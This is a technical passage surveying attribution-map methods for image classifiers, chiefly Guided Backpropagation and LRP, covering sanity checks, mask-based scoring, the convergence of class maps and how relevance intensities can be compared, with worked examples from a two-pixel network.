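The healthy baselines did best overall, and the gain was largest for manometry, where the argument about missing signals applies most directly. On chest X-rays, the blurred copy did almost as well. Even the best manometry map placed 72% of its attribution outside the marked area, so a better baseline solves only part of the problem. Replacing the black baseline with a white one made the manometry maps slightly worse, which suggests that no single brightness can represent the absence of a signal across a whole image of this kind.

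### When the missing thing has no pixel of its own

In an image of a centred digit, a missing stroke corresponds to the pixels where it would have been. Features missing from a photograph rarely correspond to specific pixels. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, argue that networks often use the absence of a feature as evidence, and that ordinary attribution maps mostly fail to show it. For example, a photograph of an Irish setter can score higher for that breed because it contains no spaniel's snout, but no particular pixel represents the missing snout. Black pixels can't represent it either, because black in a photograph may be fur or shadow.

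Their remedy is to compute maps for the same class on images of other classes. If a spaniel's snout counts against "Irish setter", a map of the setter score for a photograph of a spaniel should mark the snout as negative. The smudged gap pixel, which has a relevance of −1.5 for "4", is a small example. Guided Backpropagation is a poor choice for this test because it discards negative signals at the ReLUs and may leave the snout grey.

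To test whether real networks contain such signals, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most strongly activated each channel in a network's last layer before the classifier. They pasted a small patch into a corner of each image and measured the channel's activation again. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the average activation was 0.18 without a patch and 0.16 with a random one. It fell to 0.03 with patches that had activated the channel least. The experiment shows that particular content can suppress a channel from anywhere in the image. It is weaker evidence of how often this decides a classification, because the researchers picked the patches for their low activation.

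The consequences are clearer in their skin cancer example, where they trained classifiers on images in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch next to it and no malignant one did. They penalized one classifier whenever its "benign" score depended on the patch, which is a standard way to remove such a shortcut. It still recognized only 17% of malignant lesions when a patch was present, because it had learned to treat the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. When they also penalized the patch's negative attribution in the "malignant" score, the figure rose to 43%. Someone who looked only at maps of the "benign" score would have thought the shortcut was mostly gone.

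### Scoring a map against an outline of the object

Researchers often grade attribution maps by comparing them with a mask, a hand-drawn outline of the object. This penalizes maps that mark gaps. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) introduces Dual-Polarity Precision, a mask-based score that takes signs into account. It averages the share of positive attribution inside the mask and the share of negative attribution outside it. A map with no negative values gets 0 for the second share, so it can't score above 0.5.

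For the clean two-pixel image, a mask of the digit would contain the stroke pixel and leave out the gap pixel. The maps then score as follows:

| Map | Stroke | Gap | Positive inside | Negative outside | Dual-Polarity Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 2 | −2 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Basic LRP, dark = −1 | 1 | 3 | 25% | None | 0.125 |
| Basic LRP, dark = 0 | 2 | 0 | 100% | None | 0.5 |
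| Bounded-pixel rule, positive-only above | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | None | 0.25 |

The LRP map that doesn't mark the gap scores four times as high as the one that does. Guided Backpropagation gets a perfect score, but for the wrong reason. The metric treats the −2 at the gap pixel as evidence against "4" in the background, but it means that the pixel should stay dark.

Bach and colleagues had already decided against using masks for their digits. They argued that where an object's shape matters, pixels outside it can rightly have high relevance, so a metric that requires zero or negative values there would give a correct map a lower score. Cedro and Chlebus similarly acknowledge that useful medical context may lie outside the marked region.

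Cedro and Chlebus applied the score to 11 networks and five attribution methods, which did not include LRP or Guided Backpropagation. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and a related method all scored between 0.495 and 0.504 on three sets of images, about what random signs would give. They interpret this as evidence that the attributions match the masks poorly. For plain gradients, a simpler explanation is that even an accurate map would have both signs inside the mask. A dog with dark and light fur, for example, has some pixels that should stay dark and others that should stay bright.

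Geiger and colleagues also found reason to doubt that a medical mask contains everything a classifier uses. They deleted all attributions outside the mask, then replaced pixels in the order given by the remaining attributions. If the mask held all the evidence, the classifier's confidence should have dropped quickly, but it didn't on any of their three datasets. The test can't show whether the classifier relied on other areas or was confused by the replaced pixels.

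A larger mask helps only partly. If it includes the open top of the 4, basic LRP with dark pixels at −1 rises from 0.125 to 0.5, because all its positive relevance now lies inside the mask. Guided Backpropagation falls from 1 to 0.5, because its −2 now counts as an error.

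## Checking that the map depends on the class and the trained weights

A map can show an object's outline without reflecting the network's decision, because the outline is already in the photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several kinds of map with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Guided Backpropagation maps were among the most similar to the edge detector's output.

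A class comparison computes maps of the same image for two classes. If the maps for "cat" and "dog" are the same, neither can explain why the network predicted "cat". A randomisation test replaces trained weights with random numbers and computes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't depend on the trained values of those weights.

The comparison class should look quite different from the original, because most of the features that are evidence for a Persian cat are also evidence for a tabby, so the two classes may correctly produce similar maps. Both maps need the same colour scale.

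### Both checks on the two-pixel network

Guided Backpropagation passes the class comparison here. For "4", it assigns 2 to the stroke pixel and −2 to the gap pixel. If the score for "9" is h2, as before, it assigns 1 to both pixels for that class.

For the randomisation test, suppose the output weights of 2 and −1 are replaced with random values of 0.5 and −3.

| | Trained weights | Random weights |
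|---|---|---|
| Score for "4" | 3 | −2 |
| Gradient (stroke, gap) | 1, −3 | −2.5, −3.5 |
| Guided Backpropagation (stroke, gap) | 2, −2 | 0.5, −0.5 |

The network no longer recognizes the 4, and the stroke pixel's gradient has changed sign. But after rescaling, the two guided maps are identical. This happens whenever h1 gets a positive weight and h2 a negative one, which is a quarter of the time if each sign is equally likely.

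### Randomising trained networks

Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and on smaller networks trained on digits and pictures of clothing. They randomised Inception v3 in 17 steps, from the output down to the pixels, and in a separate experiment randomised one layer at a time. They compared the maps from before and after randomisation using rank correlation, which measures whether the pixels keep their order, and two measures of visual similarity.

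The plain gradient changed substantially when layers were randomised, but Guided Backpropagation showed no change, however many layers were randomised. This was partly due to a software error. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the guided maps identical when the early layers were random. In that paper's own tests, the guided map still stayed the same when the last layer was randomised.

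Nie and colleagues found the same pattern in VGG-16. With trained convolutional layers and random dense layers, the guided map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network. When they randomised only the first convolutional layer, the map became blurry. Guided Backpropagation therefore depends mainly on the trained weights in the convolutional layers, and hardly on those in the final layers that turn features into class scores.

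Gradient times input equals basic LRP in a ReLU network. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks, the shape of a bird remained visible in the gradient-times-input map, because multiplying by the input copies the image's structure into the map. The rank correlation also remained high when the signs were dropped, but it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random when they were kept. Someone who checks only the magnitudes in a basic LRP map could therefore wrongly conclude that the map does not depend on the weights.

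Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new images. Their guided backpropagation map of a handwritten 0 looked different from the original, but it still had positive values across most of the digit, so an analyst could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

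### How Guided Backpropagation recovers the image

Nie and colleagues explain the guided maps with a small network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer, all with random weights. Each filter in the convolutional layer covers a small patch of the image. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The ReLU switches off every filter whose weighted sum for the patch is negative. The filters that stay active all resemble the patch to some degree.
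2. In the backward pass, each active filter is multiplied by a signal from the output. In a plain gradient, about half of these signals are negative, so the filters largely cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the positive signals.
3. The result is a sum of filters that all resemble the patch. With enough filters, their differences average out and the sum approaches the patch itself, whichever class the map is for.

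Suppose a patch has two pixels with values 1 and 0, and three active filters have weights (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). If all three signals are 1, the filters add up to (2.4, 0), a stronger copy of the patch. If the signals are −1, 1 and −1, the plain gradient is (−1, 1.4), which looks nothing like the patch. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the second filter, whose signal is positive, and gives (0.7, 0.7). This is closer to the patch, and with hundreds of filters the match would be much better.

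Small patches need fewer filters to recover than large ones. A 3 by 3 colour patch has 27 numbers, and Nie and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 filters are enough to recover it with an error below 0.1. A fully connected layer has to recover the whole image, which is 150,528 numbers for a typical ImageNet photograph. In their experiment, a random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognizable cat, while a fully connected one with 4,096 neurons produced noise.

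The proof assumes many filters and independent random weights from a normal distribution with mean zero. It also treats all patches as equally strong and ignores the image's borders. Trained weights don't meet these conditions, and Nie and colleagues expect them to give only a partial recovery of the image.

Their explanation of why the trained network's map ignores the class is weaker. They compared two neurons in VGG-16's first dense layer, found that the neurons had similar weight histograms, and inferred that all neurons in the layer would produce nearly the same map. But two neurons can have the same weights in a different order, which gives identical histograms and different maps.

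The experiments are more convincing. For 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues measured the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes, and found it was much larger for plain gradients than for Guided Backpropagation, in both trained and random networks. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

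The guided maps for "4" and "9" differ in the two-pixel network, so Nie and colleagues' conclusion that guided maps are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions is too general. For large convolutional classifiers like VGG-16, though, it is reasonable to assume that a guided map isn't specific to the class unless a comparison shows otherwise.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends the proof to positive-only LRP and to random weights that are not normally distributed, as long as no direction is more likely than another.

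### Why positive-only LRP maps become alike

Sixt and colleagues give a different explanation for LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, where no neuron passes down a negative share of its relevance. Each layer's shares form a matrix, and multiplying these matrices together gives the map.

Suppose every layer has two neurons. The left neuron passes 0.7 of its relevance to the left neuron in the layer below and 0.3 to the right neuron there. The right neuron passes 0.4 to the left and 0.6 to the right. The map for "cat" starts with all the relevance in the left neuron, and the map for "dog" starts with all of it in the right.

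| Layers passed | "Cat" (left, right) | "Dog" (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

Each layer mixes the relevance further and shrinks the difference between the classes to 30% of its previous size. After five layers, the maps are practically the same. The product of the matrices is then close to rank one, meaning its columns are all nearly multiples of a single column. Nearly the same pattern therefore comes out at the bottom, whatever relevance enters at the top. The class can change only the pattern's sign and overall strength, and rescaling removes the difference in strength.

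Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron passed 1.4 times its relevance straight down and −0.4 times its relevance to the other side, the difference between the classes would grow by a factor of 1.8 per layer. The basic rule allows negative shares, so its maps for different classes can stay distinct.

The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit. It excludes limits in which a column is all zeros or two columns are orthogonal. Dense layers meet these conditions. Convolutional layers spread relevance only between nearby positions, so the maps become alike more slowly across the image. A real network has finitely many layers, so how alike its maps become has to be measured.

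Sixt and colleagues measured this convergence by sending two random sets of relevance back through a network and comparing their directions with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are identical. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network. For positive-only LRP, the median similarity was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. Relevance also converged with the common setting α = 2, β = 1, despite its negative shares. Much larger values of α and β prevented convergence but produced noisy maps.

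The paper also compares positive-only LRP maps of one photograph for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in VGG-16. With both maps scaled from 0 to 1, it reports a difference of 0.000371 between them. This difference is too small to see, so either map could be shown as the explanation for the other animal.

### Subtracting the map of the other classes

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) had already found, in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, that LRP marked both animals in a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, whichever class they chose to explain. They used the bounded-pixel rule in the first layer and positive-only sharing above it. On three networks, the maps for the top three classes and for ten randomly chosen classes were almost identical.

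The argument about non-negative shares explains this better than the reason they gave, which is that the ReLUs and pooling layers select the same neurons for every class. That can't be the whole explanation, because the plain gradient also passes through both and does change with the class.

Their remedy, contrastive LRP, makes one map for the chosen class and another for its opposite, subtracts the second from the first and sets negative results to zero. They define the opposite either by dividing the chosen class's score equally among all the other classes or by reversing the signs of the weights that lead to the chosen class.

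In the two-pixel network, positive-only LRP gives both pixels 1.5 for "4". The only other class is "9", so the opposite map starts with the same score of 3 at "9". All of it goes to h2, which divides it equally between the stroke pixel and the bias. Subtracting gives:

- stroke pixel: 1.5 − 1.5 = 0
- gap pixel: 1.5 − 0 = 1.5

Only the gap pixel remains, as in the earlier map of "4" minus "9".

The equal-shares version needs only one backward pass. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) starts the pass with the full score at the chosen class and an equal negative share of that score at each other class. With 1,000 classes and a score of 20, each of the other 999 classes starts at about −0.02.

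On the photograph of the zebra and the elephant, contrastive LRP marked only the animal whose class was being explained. It also located objects better than ordinary LRP on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that similar classes still get similar maps, and that the marked areas don't always make sense to a person.

Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not remove the underlying convergence. When the two maps are nearly identical, rescaling stretches their difference over the full range of colours, so a bright pixel in a contrastive map may represent a very small difference. Setting negative results to zero also removes the evidence against the class.

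### Combining rules in different layers

Another remedy is to use the basic rule in the dense layers near the output and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below. Sixt and colleagues found that this helps in VGG-16, which has three dense layers. When they randomised the weights, the strength of whole regions of the map changed, but the fine detail within each region stayed the same. A reader may therefore be able to say that the region around the dog's head counted towards "dog", but not that the edge of its ear did.

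The same combination didn't solve the problem in ResNet-50. That network averages each feature over the whole image before its single dense layer, so the backward pass starts with the same signal at every position. The convolutional layers below then mix the relevance as before. So even if a set of rules works on one network, the maps for different classes need to be compared again on another.

### Objections to randomisation tests

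Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP do worse than gradients on randomisation tests, but clearly better when researchers blur the marked parts of the image and measure how the score changes. Several of them helped develop LRP, so they have a stake in the question, but readers can check their arguments independently.

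One objection is that the test rewards noise. A method that drew random dots without using the network would produce a completely different map each time and score very well. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they score well.

Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake relevant. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a layer has two groups with the same number of neurons, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By their theorem, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution under random weights.

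Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so an accurate map should change little. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

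These are good reasons to expect some similarity after randomisation. They don't explain near-identical maps for a cat and a dog, because comparing classes doesn't change the trained network. The class comparison is therefore easier to run and interpret for a reader with one map to check.

Zheng and colleagues dispute the role of strong activations. In the higher layers of VGG-16, maps made from only the strongest 10% of a layer's activations were almost the same as maps made from only the weakest 10%. When they deleted most of the upper layers' weights instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. So these maps can respond to changes in the upper layers, even though randomising the weights barely affects them.

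Other researchers have revised the test. Binder and colleagues cite work in which integrated gradients passes only when the signs are kept. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result also depends on the task. If every class depends on the same central object, even a good method may mark the same place before and after randomisation. The paper's version of the test therefore controls where the relevant features for each class appear. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Guided Backpropagation passes this version. A result from one task may therefore not hold for another, but this is no reason to trust a guided map that fails on the reader's own network.

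### Results from 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated the randomisation test on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. With the whole network randomised, maps from an alpha-beta version of LRP still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of any method tested. On VGG-16, maps from LRP with the epsilon rule had a correlation of 0.341. These maps clearly changed, but part of their structure didn't come from training.

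The paper also compares the routes that relevance takes through the network, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical routes to 1 for routes with nothing in common. This distance rose sharply as soon as the first layer was random, even where the pictures stayed similar. Those pictures stayed similar because much of the change was lost when the routes were added up at the pixels. This finding is useful to people who design attribution methods, but someone looking at the finished picture still can't see that the routes have changed.

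SplitLRP, a newer variant that first rewrites the network as the difference between two simpler functions, can do worse. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that the new SplitLRP map had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original.

Whether a map passes this test can depend on the measure of similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised the weights of a small vision transformer that produces its own attribution map. The maps before and after had a negative rank correlation, and their strongest tenth of patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would give. Yet their cosine similarity was 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure.

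Four pixels are enough to reproduce this. The maps (5, 6, 5, 4) and (5, 4, 5, 6) have a cosine similarity of 0.96 because all their values are positive and close together. Their rank correlation is −1 because the strongest and weakest pixels swap places. Cedro and Chlebus measure change as one minus the absolute correlation, so a map with every sign reversed counts as unchanged. For a map whose signs carry meaning, a signed rank correlation and the overlap of the strongest pixels are better measures to report.

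A map can pass both checks and still be wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, and the random-dots example shows why.

### Using a map that fails

A map that is the same for "cat" and "dog" can't explain why the network scored one higher than the other, but it may still show which parts of the image the network's filters responded to. In Zheng and colleagues' example, a guided map from an untrained VGG-16 reproduced the whole photograph of a bird, while the map from the trained network kept the bird's edges and left out the leaves and branches. The difference reflects what the network learned to filter out, though not what it used for a particular class.

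Such a map can also help locate an object when the image contains only one. Gu and colleagues covered a small patch at the strongest point of each map and measured the drop in the correct class's output. On VGG-16, the drop was 0.448 for Guided Backpropagation, 0.371 for LRP and at most 0.391 for contrastive LRP. Guided Backpropagation caused the largest drop even though its map depends little on the class. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a method that finds the object will usually find evidence for the correct class, but this no longer works when a picture contains both a cat and a dog.

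Sixt and colleagues suggest that brain scans for Alzheimer's disease may be another suitable case, which is plausible but untested. Simple local features can indicate the disease, and the scans contain little conflicting evidence, so a map that doesn't depend on the later layers may lose less information.

Adebayo and colleagues are stricter, and would use a map that doesn't depend on the weights only for tasks where knowing the network's architecture is enough. This rules out finding faults in a trained model. A map that changes with the weights of the early layers but not the later ones is somewhat more informative. For instance, it could reveal that the early filters respond to a watermark in the corner of a photograph, but a separate test would be needed to determine whether the watermark affected the class score.

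## What relevance intensity can be compared with

A strong colour in an attribution map means a pixel's value is high compared with the other pixels in the same map. To compare it with something else, such as a whole region, another class or another image, readers usually need the underlying numerical values.

### Two pixels in the same map

For the clean two-pixel image, basic LRP attributes three times as much of the score to the gap pixel (relevance 3) as to the stroke pixel (relevance 1). The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules gave ratios from 1 to 2.2, so the ratio depends on the rule as well as the network.

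Percentages can mislead when some of the relevance is negative. The gap pixel's relevance is 100% of the score, but the stroke pixel still has 33%, and the bias has −33%.

Under Guided Backpropagation, a pixel's intensity isn't a share of the score, because the map's values don't add up to it. In the two-pixel network, the values are 2 and −2, which add up to 0, but the score is 3. Even within one map, intensity is a weak basis for comparing pixels, because the method leaves out some of the paths that affect the score.

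Guided values also depend on the units of the input. Suppose a programmer codes pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 and divides the first-layer weights by 255 to keep the scores the same. Every guided value is then 255 times smaller. Basic LRP's relevances don't change, because it multiplies by the pixel value, which is 255 times larger.

### One bright pixel and a large faint region

Suppose LRP divides a score of 3 between a single pixel and a region of 300 pixels:

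| | Pixels | Relevance per pixel | Total relevance | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 20% |
| Region | 300 | 0.008 | 2.4 | 80% |

The single pixel is 75 times as intense as any pixel in the region, but the region holds four times as much relevance in total. If black stands for 0 and white for 0.6, the region has about 1% of the maximum brightness and looks black. Someone looking only at the picture would conclude that one pixel explains the whole score.

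Adding up the relevance in each region solves this problem but can favor large regions. In *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) trained a network to recognize Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and found that the summed relevance in each anatomical area mostly followed the area's size. They therefore added two measures that correct for size. Density is the sum divided by the number of voxels (three-dimensional pixels), and gain compares an area's value with its value in the average healthy person.

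The three measures can rank areas differently. In the example above, the region has the larger sum and the single pixel has the higher density. If the average healthy scan had a relevance of 0.5 at the pixel and 0.4 across the region, the gain would be 1.2 for the pixel and 6 for the region, so the region would rank higher on gain as well as on sum.

Böhle and colleagues favour density for finding signs of disease, because low values across a large area may be random fluctuation, while a small cluster of high values may mark a real sign. Density makes sense for a disease that starts in small structures, but it would understate one that affects a large area slightly. They also worked mainly with positive-only LRP. In a map with both positive and negative relevances, a region with values of 5 and −5 sums to 0, so it is better to add up the positive and negative values separately.

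### Maps for two classes or two images

Suppose a second image has a score of 30 and ten times the relevance at every pixel, so its single pixel has 6 and each pixel in the region has 0.08. A program that scales each picture to its own maximum draws both single pixels white and both regions nearly black. The two pictures are identical, although the second image's score is ten times the first's.

The same happens with maps for two classes. If the score for "9" is h2, basic LRP gives the stroke pixel a relevance of 1 for both "4" and "9". The strongest value is 3 in the map for "4" and 1 in the map for "9", so when each map is scaled to its own maximum, the stroke pixel looks three times as strong in the map for "9".

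One way to make relevance maps comparable is to use a shared colour scale, which shows absolute amounts. Böhle and colleagues used one for all their LRP maps of the Alzheimer's score. The maps of healthy people also showed some relevance for Alzheimer's, but very little. If each map had its own scale, a healthy person's map could look as intense as a patient's.

The other way is to divide each map by its score, so that each pixel's value is its share of the score. In the example, the single pixel then has a share of 20% in both images. This fails when positive and negative relevance nearly cancel. With relevances of 3 and −2.97, the score is 0.03 and the first pixel's share is 10,000%.

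A larger total doesn't mean the network is more certain, because certainty also depends on the other classes' scores. With only two classes, scoring 30 and 29, softmax gives the first a probability of about 73%. With scores of 3 and −5, it gives the first more than 99.9%.

### Does zero mean uninformative?

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) questions two assumptions that people usually make when they read a map: that a pixel at zero gave the network no information, and that a pixel at 8 matters twice as much as one at 4. Schwenke and Atzmueller tested attribution methods on 21 small datasets built from logical rules, where it is possible to work out which inputs the correct answer requires.

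Each dataset uses one or more logic gates. An AND gate is true if all its inputs are true, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. Every input is needed to show that an AND gate is true, but one false input is enough to show that it is false. The datasets also contain inputs that have no effect on the correct answer.

These irrelevant inputs replace zero as the reference point. A needed input should score higher than every irrelevant one. Suppose two needed inputs score 0.5 and 0.2, and two irrelevant ones score 0.3 and −0.1. The needed input at 0.2 counts as missed because an irrelevant input scores 0.3, even though 0.2 is above zero.

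The study covered 14 methods that give one score per input, on small convolutional networks and transformers. It focused on networks that classified every test case correctly. Because the meaning of a negative score varies between methods, Schwenke and Atzmueller tried three readings. For scores of −4, −1, 0 and 2, they work as follows:

| Reading | Scores used | Input at −4 |
|---|---|---|
| As it is | −4, −1, 0, 2 | Least relevant |
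| Negatives set to zero | 0, 0, 0, 2 | Tied for least relevant |
| Absolute value | 4, 1, 0, 2 | Most relevant |

For each method, the study kept the way of reading its map that missed needed inputs in the fewest cases. Standard LRP did best with negative values set to zero. Absolute values worked best for the deconvnet and for Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. The study did not test Guided Backpropagation on its own.

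The result for LRP is weak evidence about what negative relevance means. If a needed input scores −3 and an irrelevant one −1, the needed input counts as missed. Setting both scores to zero creates a tie, which isn't a miss under the paper's definition. Treating negative scores as zero can therefore never produce more misses than leaving them as they are.

The table shows results for six of the methods, averaged over the datasets with equal weight for each class. The overall rank also depends on other measures.

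| Method | Relevant inputs missed | Cases with a needed input missed | Overall rank of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 22% | 26% | Joint 1st |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 22% | 28% | 10th |
| Deconvnet | 25% | 32% | 5th |
| LRP-Rollout | 29% | 35% | Joint 1st |
| Grad-CAM | 39% | 46% | 12th |
| Standard LRP | 39% | 46% | 9th |

Despite its name, LRP-Rollout combines a transformer's attention weights, so its high rank is little evidence about LRP. No method consistently captured all the needed inputs, and the methods generally had difficulty with XOR gates. An XOR input means nothing without the other inputs to its gate, and a single number per input can't express that dependence.

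These figures are better than chance, since random scores would miss two-thirds of the relevant inputs when there are two irrelevant ones. Some of the misses may also describe the network correctly. A network can classify every case correctly even if an irrelevant input slightly shifts its score, and an accurate map should show that shift. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge this problem, which arises because their test compares maps with the logical rule and the network only approximates that rule. The LRP result comes from one implementation, and another propagation rule might do better or worse.

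*Saliency Methods are Encoders* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2024) gives good reason not to treat zero as the boundary between relevant and irrelevant inputs. Many methods in the study gave irrelevant inputs scores above zero, and these scores varied widely between cases. In an image, an area that is unlikely to matter, such as the blank border around a digit, could serve as a reference point instead. If a pixel is no stronger than the strongest border pixels, its colour is poor evidence that it matters. This is only a rough guide, because the network may use the border.

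Weak scores can also carry information about the class. Schwenke and Atzmueller hid the inputs with low scores and trained new networks on what was left. Some of these networks gave different answers for cases whose relevant inputs looked the same after hiding, so the difference must have come from the irrelevant inputs, including which of them were hidden. This happened most often with standard LRP, at 31% on their measure, compared with 8% for the deconvnet.

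### Does twice the relevance mean twice the effect?

Schwenke and Atzmueller didn't test whether scores are proportional to importance, which is hard to test. In LRP, a pixel with twice the relevance has, by definition, twice the share of the score. Whether it also has twice the effect on the score depends on how the pixel is changed. In the two-pixel network, setting the stroke pixel to mid-grey lowers the score by 1 and setting the gap pixel to mid-grey lowers it by 3, matching their relevances. But flipping them to the opposite brightness lowers the score by 3 and 6 respectively, so the gap pixel has three times the relevance but only twice the effect.

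They also tested whether a score of 5 in one case means the same as a 5 in another. They averaged the scores that each input value received across many cases and used the averages as weights in a simple classifier. If scores are comparable between cases, this classifier should often agree with the network. It agreed 68% of the time for LRP-Rollout, 56% for standard LRP and 50% for integrated gradients, which is no better than chance.

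The study suggests that integrated gradients may produce scores that aren't comparable between cases. A simpler explanation for the low agreement may be the use of absolute values. The study used them only for the three methods with the lowest agreement, all at about 50%. Without signs, an input value that supports a class can get the same weight as one that opposes it.

### Different methods and settings

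Intensities from two methods have different units. The stroke pixel has a value of 2 under Guided Backpropagation and 1 under basic LRP, but this doesn't mean that the pixel is twice as important under the first method. It makes more sense to compare which pixels rank highest in each map.

Agreement between two maps can also be misleading. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to the image. Their plain gradient maps had an average similarity of 0.239. Using Guided Backpropagation for the ordinary network's map raised the similarity to 0.377. The networks hadn't changed, so the cleaner map made them look more alike than their gradients were.

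Some methods also give different maps of the same network when their settings change. One method slides a grey or black patch across the image and records how the score changes. Bansal and colleagues tried it on an image of a tennis ball 84 pixels wide. Patches up to 29 pixels wide gave a blank map, because they covered too little of the ball to change the score much. With a ball 19 pixels wide, large patches marked an area bigger than the ball. LIME randomly chooses which patches to alter, and it gave different maps when only the random seed changed.

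Guided Backpropagation and LRP involve no random sampling, so they should give the same map each time for the same network, image and settings. Changing LRP's settings affects intensity. Böhle and colleagues point out that giving more weight to negative contributions makes the map sparser and can reduce the relevance shown for small diseased structures surrounded by healthy-looking tissue. A structure that looks faint in one LRP map may look strong in a map of the same scan made with different settings.

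### Training the same network again

Training starts from random weights and usually presents the images in random order, so two networks with the same design and accuracy can produce different maps. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on photographs from ten classes, all with an accuracy between 87% and 89%. For each image, they divided the overall strength of the average map by the overall variation between the networks.

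This signal-to-noise ratio was 0.59 for plain gradients, so the variation was larger than the average signal. For example, if a pixel's gradients in three networks are 3, 1 and −1, their average is 1 and their standard deviation is about 1.63, so the ratio is about 0.61. One of the three gradients has the opposite sign from the average.

More elaborate methods didn't necessarily do better. The ratio was 0.70 for integrated gradients and 0.39 for SHAP, which estimates each input's contribution by combining many partial inputs. Only Grad-CAM scored above 1, with 2.36 when applied to the last layers. Deeper networks tended to have noisier maps, and wider ones had less noise.

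Woerl and colleagues didn't measure LRP or Guided Backpropagation, but basic LRP is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks. The image is the same for all the networks, so multiplying the gradient by a pixel's value scales its average and its variation by the same factor. The pixel's signal-to-noise ratio is therefore the same for basic LRP as for the gradient, unless the pixel's value is zero.

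The maps may vary because each network has learned to use different features, so the variation isn't necessarily an error in the maps. One network's map therefore can't be treated as a description of the class in general. Averaging the maps of 30 networks improves the ratio by a factor of about 5.5, but the average doesn't explain the decision of any particular network.

The choice of measure also affects how large the variation seems. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained a classifier to tell which of two networks a map came from. They define consistency as 100% if the classifier can only guess and 0% if it is always right. Deep networks averaged about 33%, compared with 94% for support vector machines, an older type of classifier with much less randomness in its training. The test is strict because a tiny difference at one pixel is enough to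 identify the network if it appears in every map.

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, found more agreement under easier conditions. They kept the main part of each network fixed and retrained only the final layers, ten times per design, to predict how people would rate the authenticity of AI-generated images. Grad-CAM maps from the same design correlated at 0.78 to 0.99. The strongest pixels were less stable. For DenseNet161, the design with the lowest agreement, two maps shared about 58% of the pixels in their strongest 5%. Maps from different designs generally agreed weakly, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well.

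The relevance of a group of inputs can be more stable across retraining than the relevance of a single input. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studies networks that plan delivery routes. Across four trainings, the most important stop was the same only about half the time, while the most important type of information was the same in 63% to 99% of comparisons. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) compares three models by how their attributions rank the regions of an image. The correlations between these rankings stayed fairly stable when the models were retrained with different random seeds. A claim that the network relied on the upper part of a digit is therefore more likely to hold after retraining than a claim that it relied on a particular pixel.

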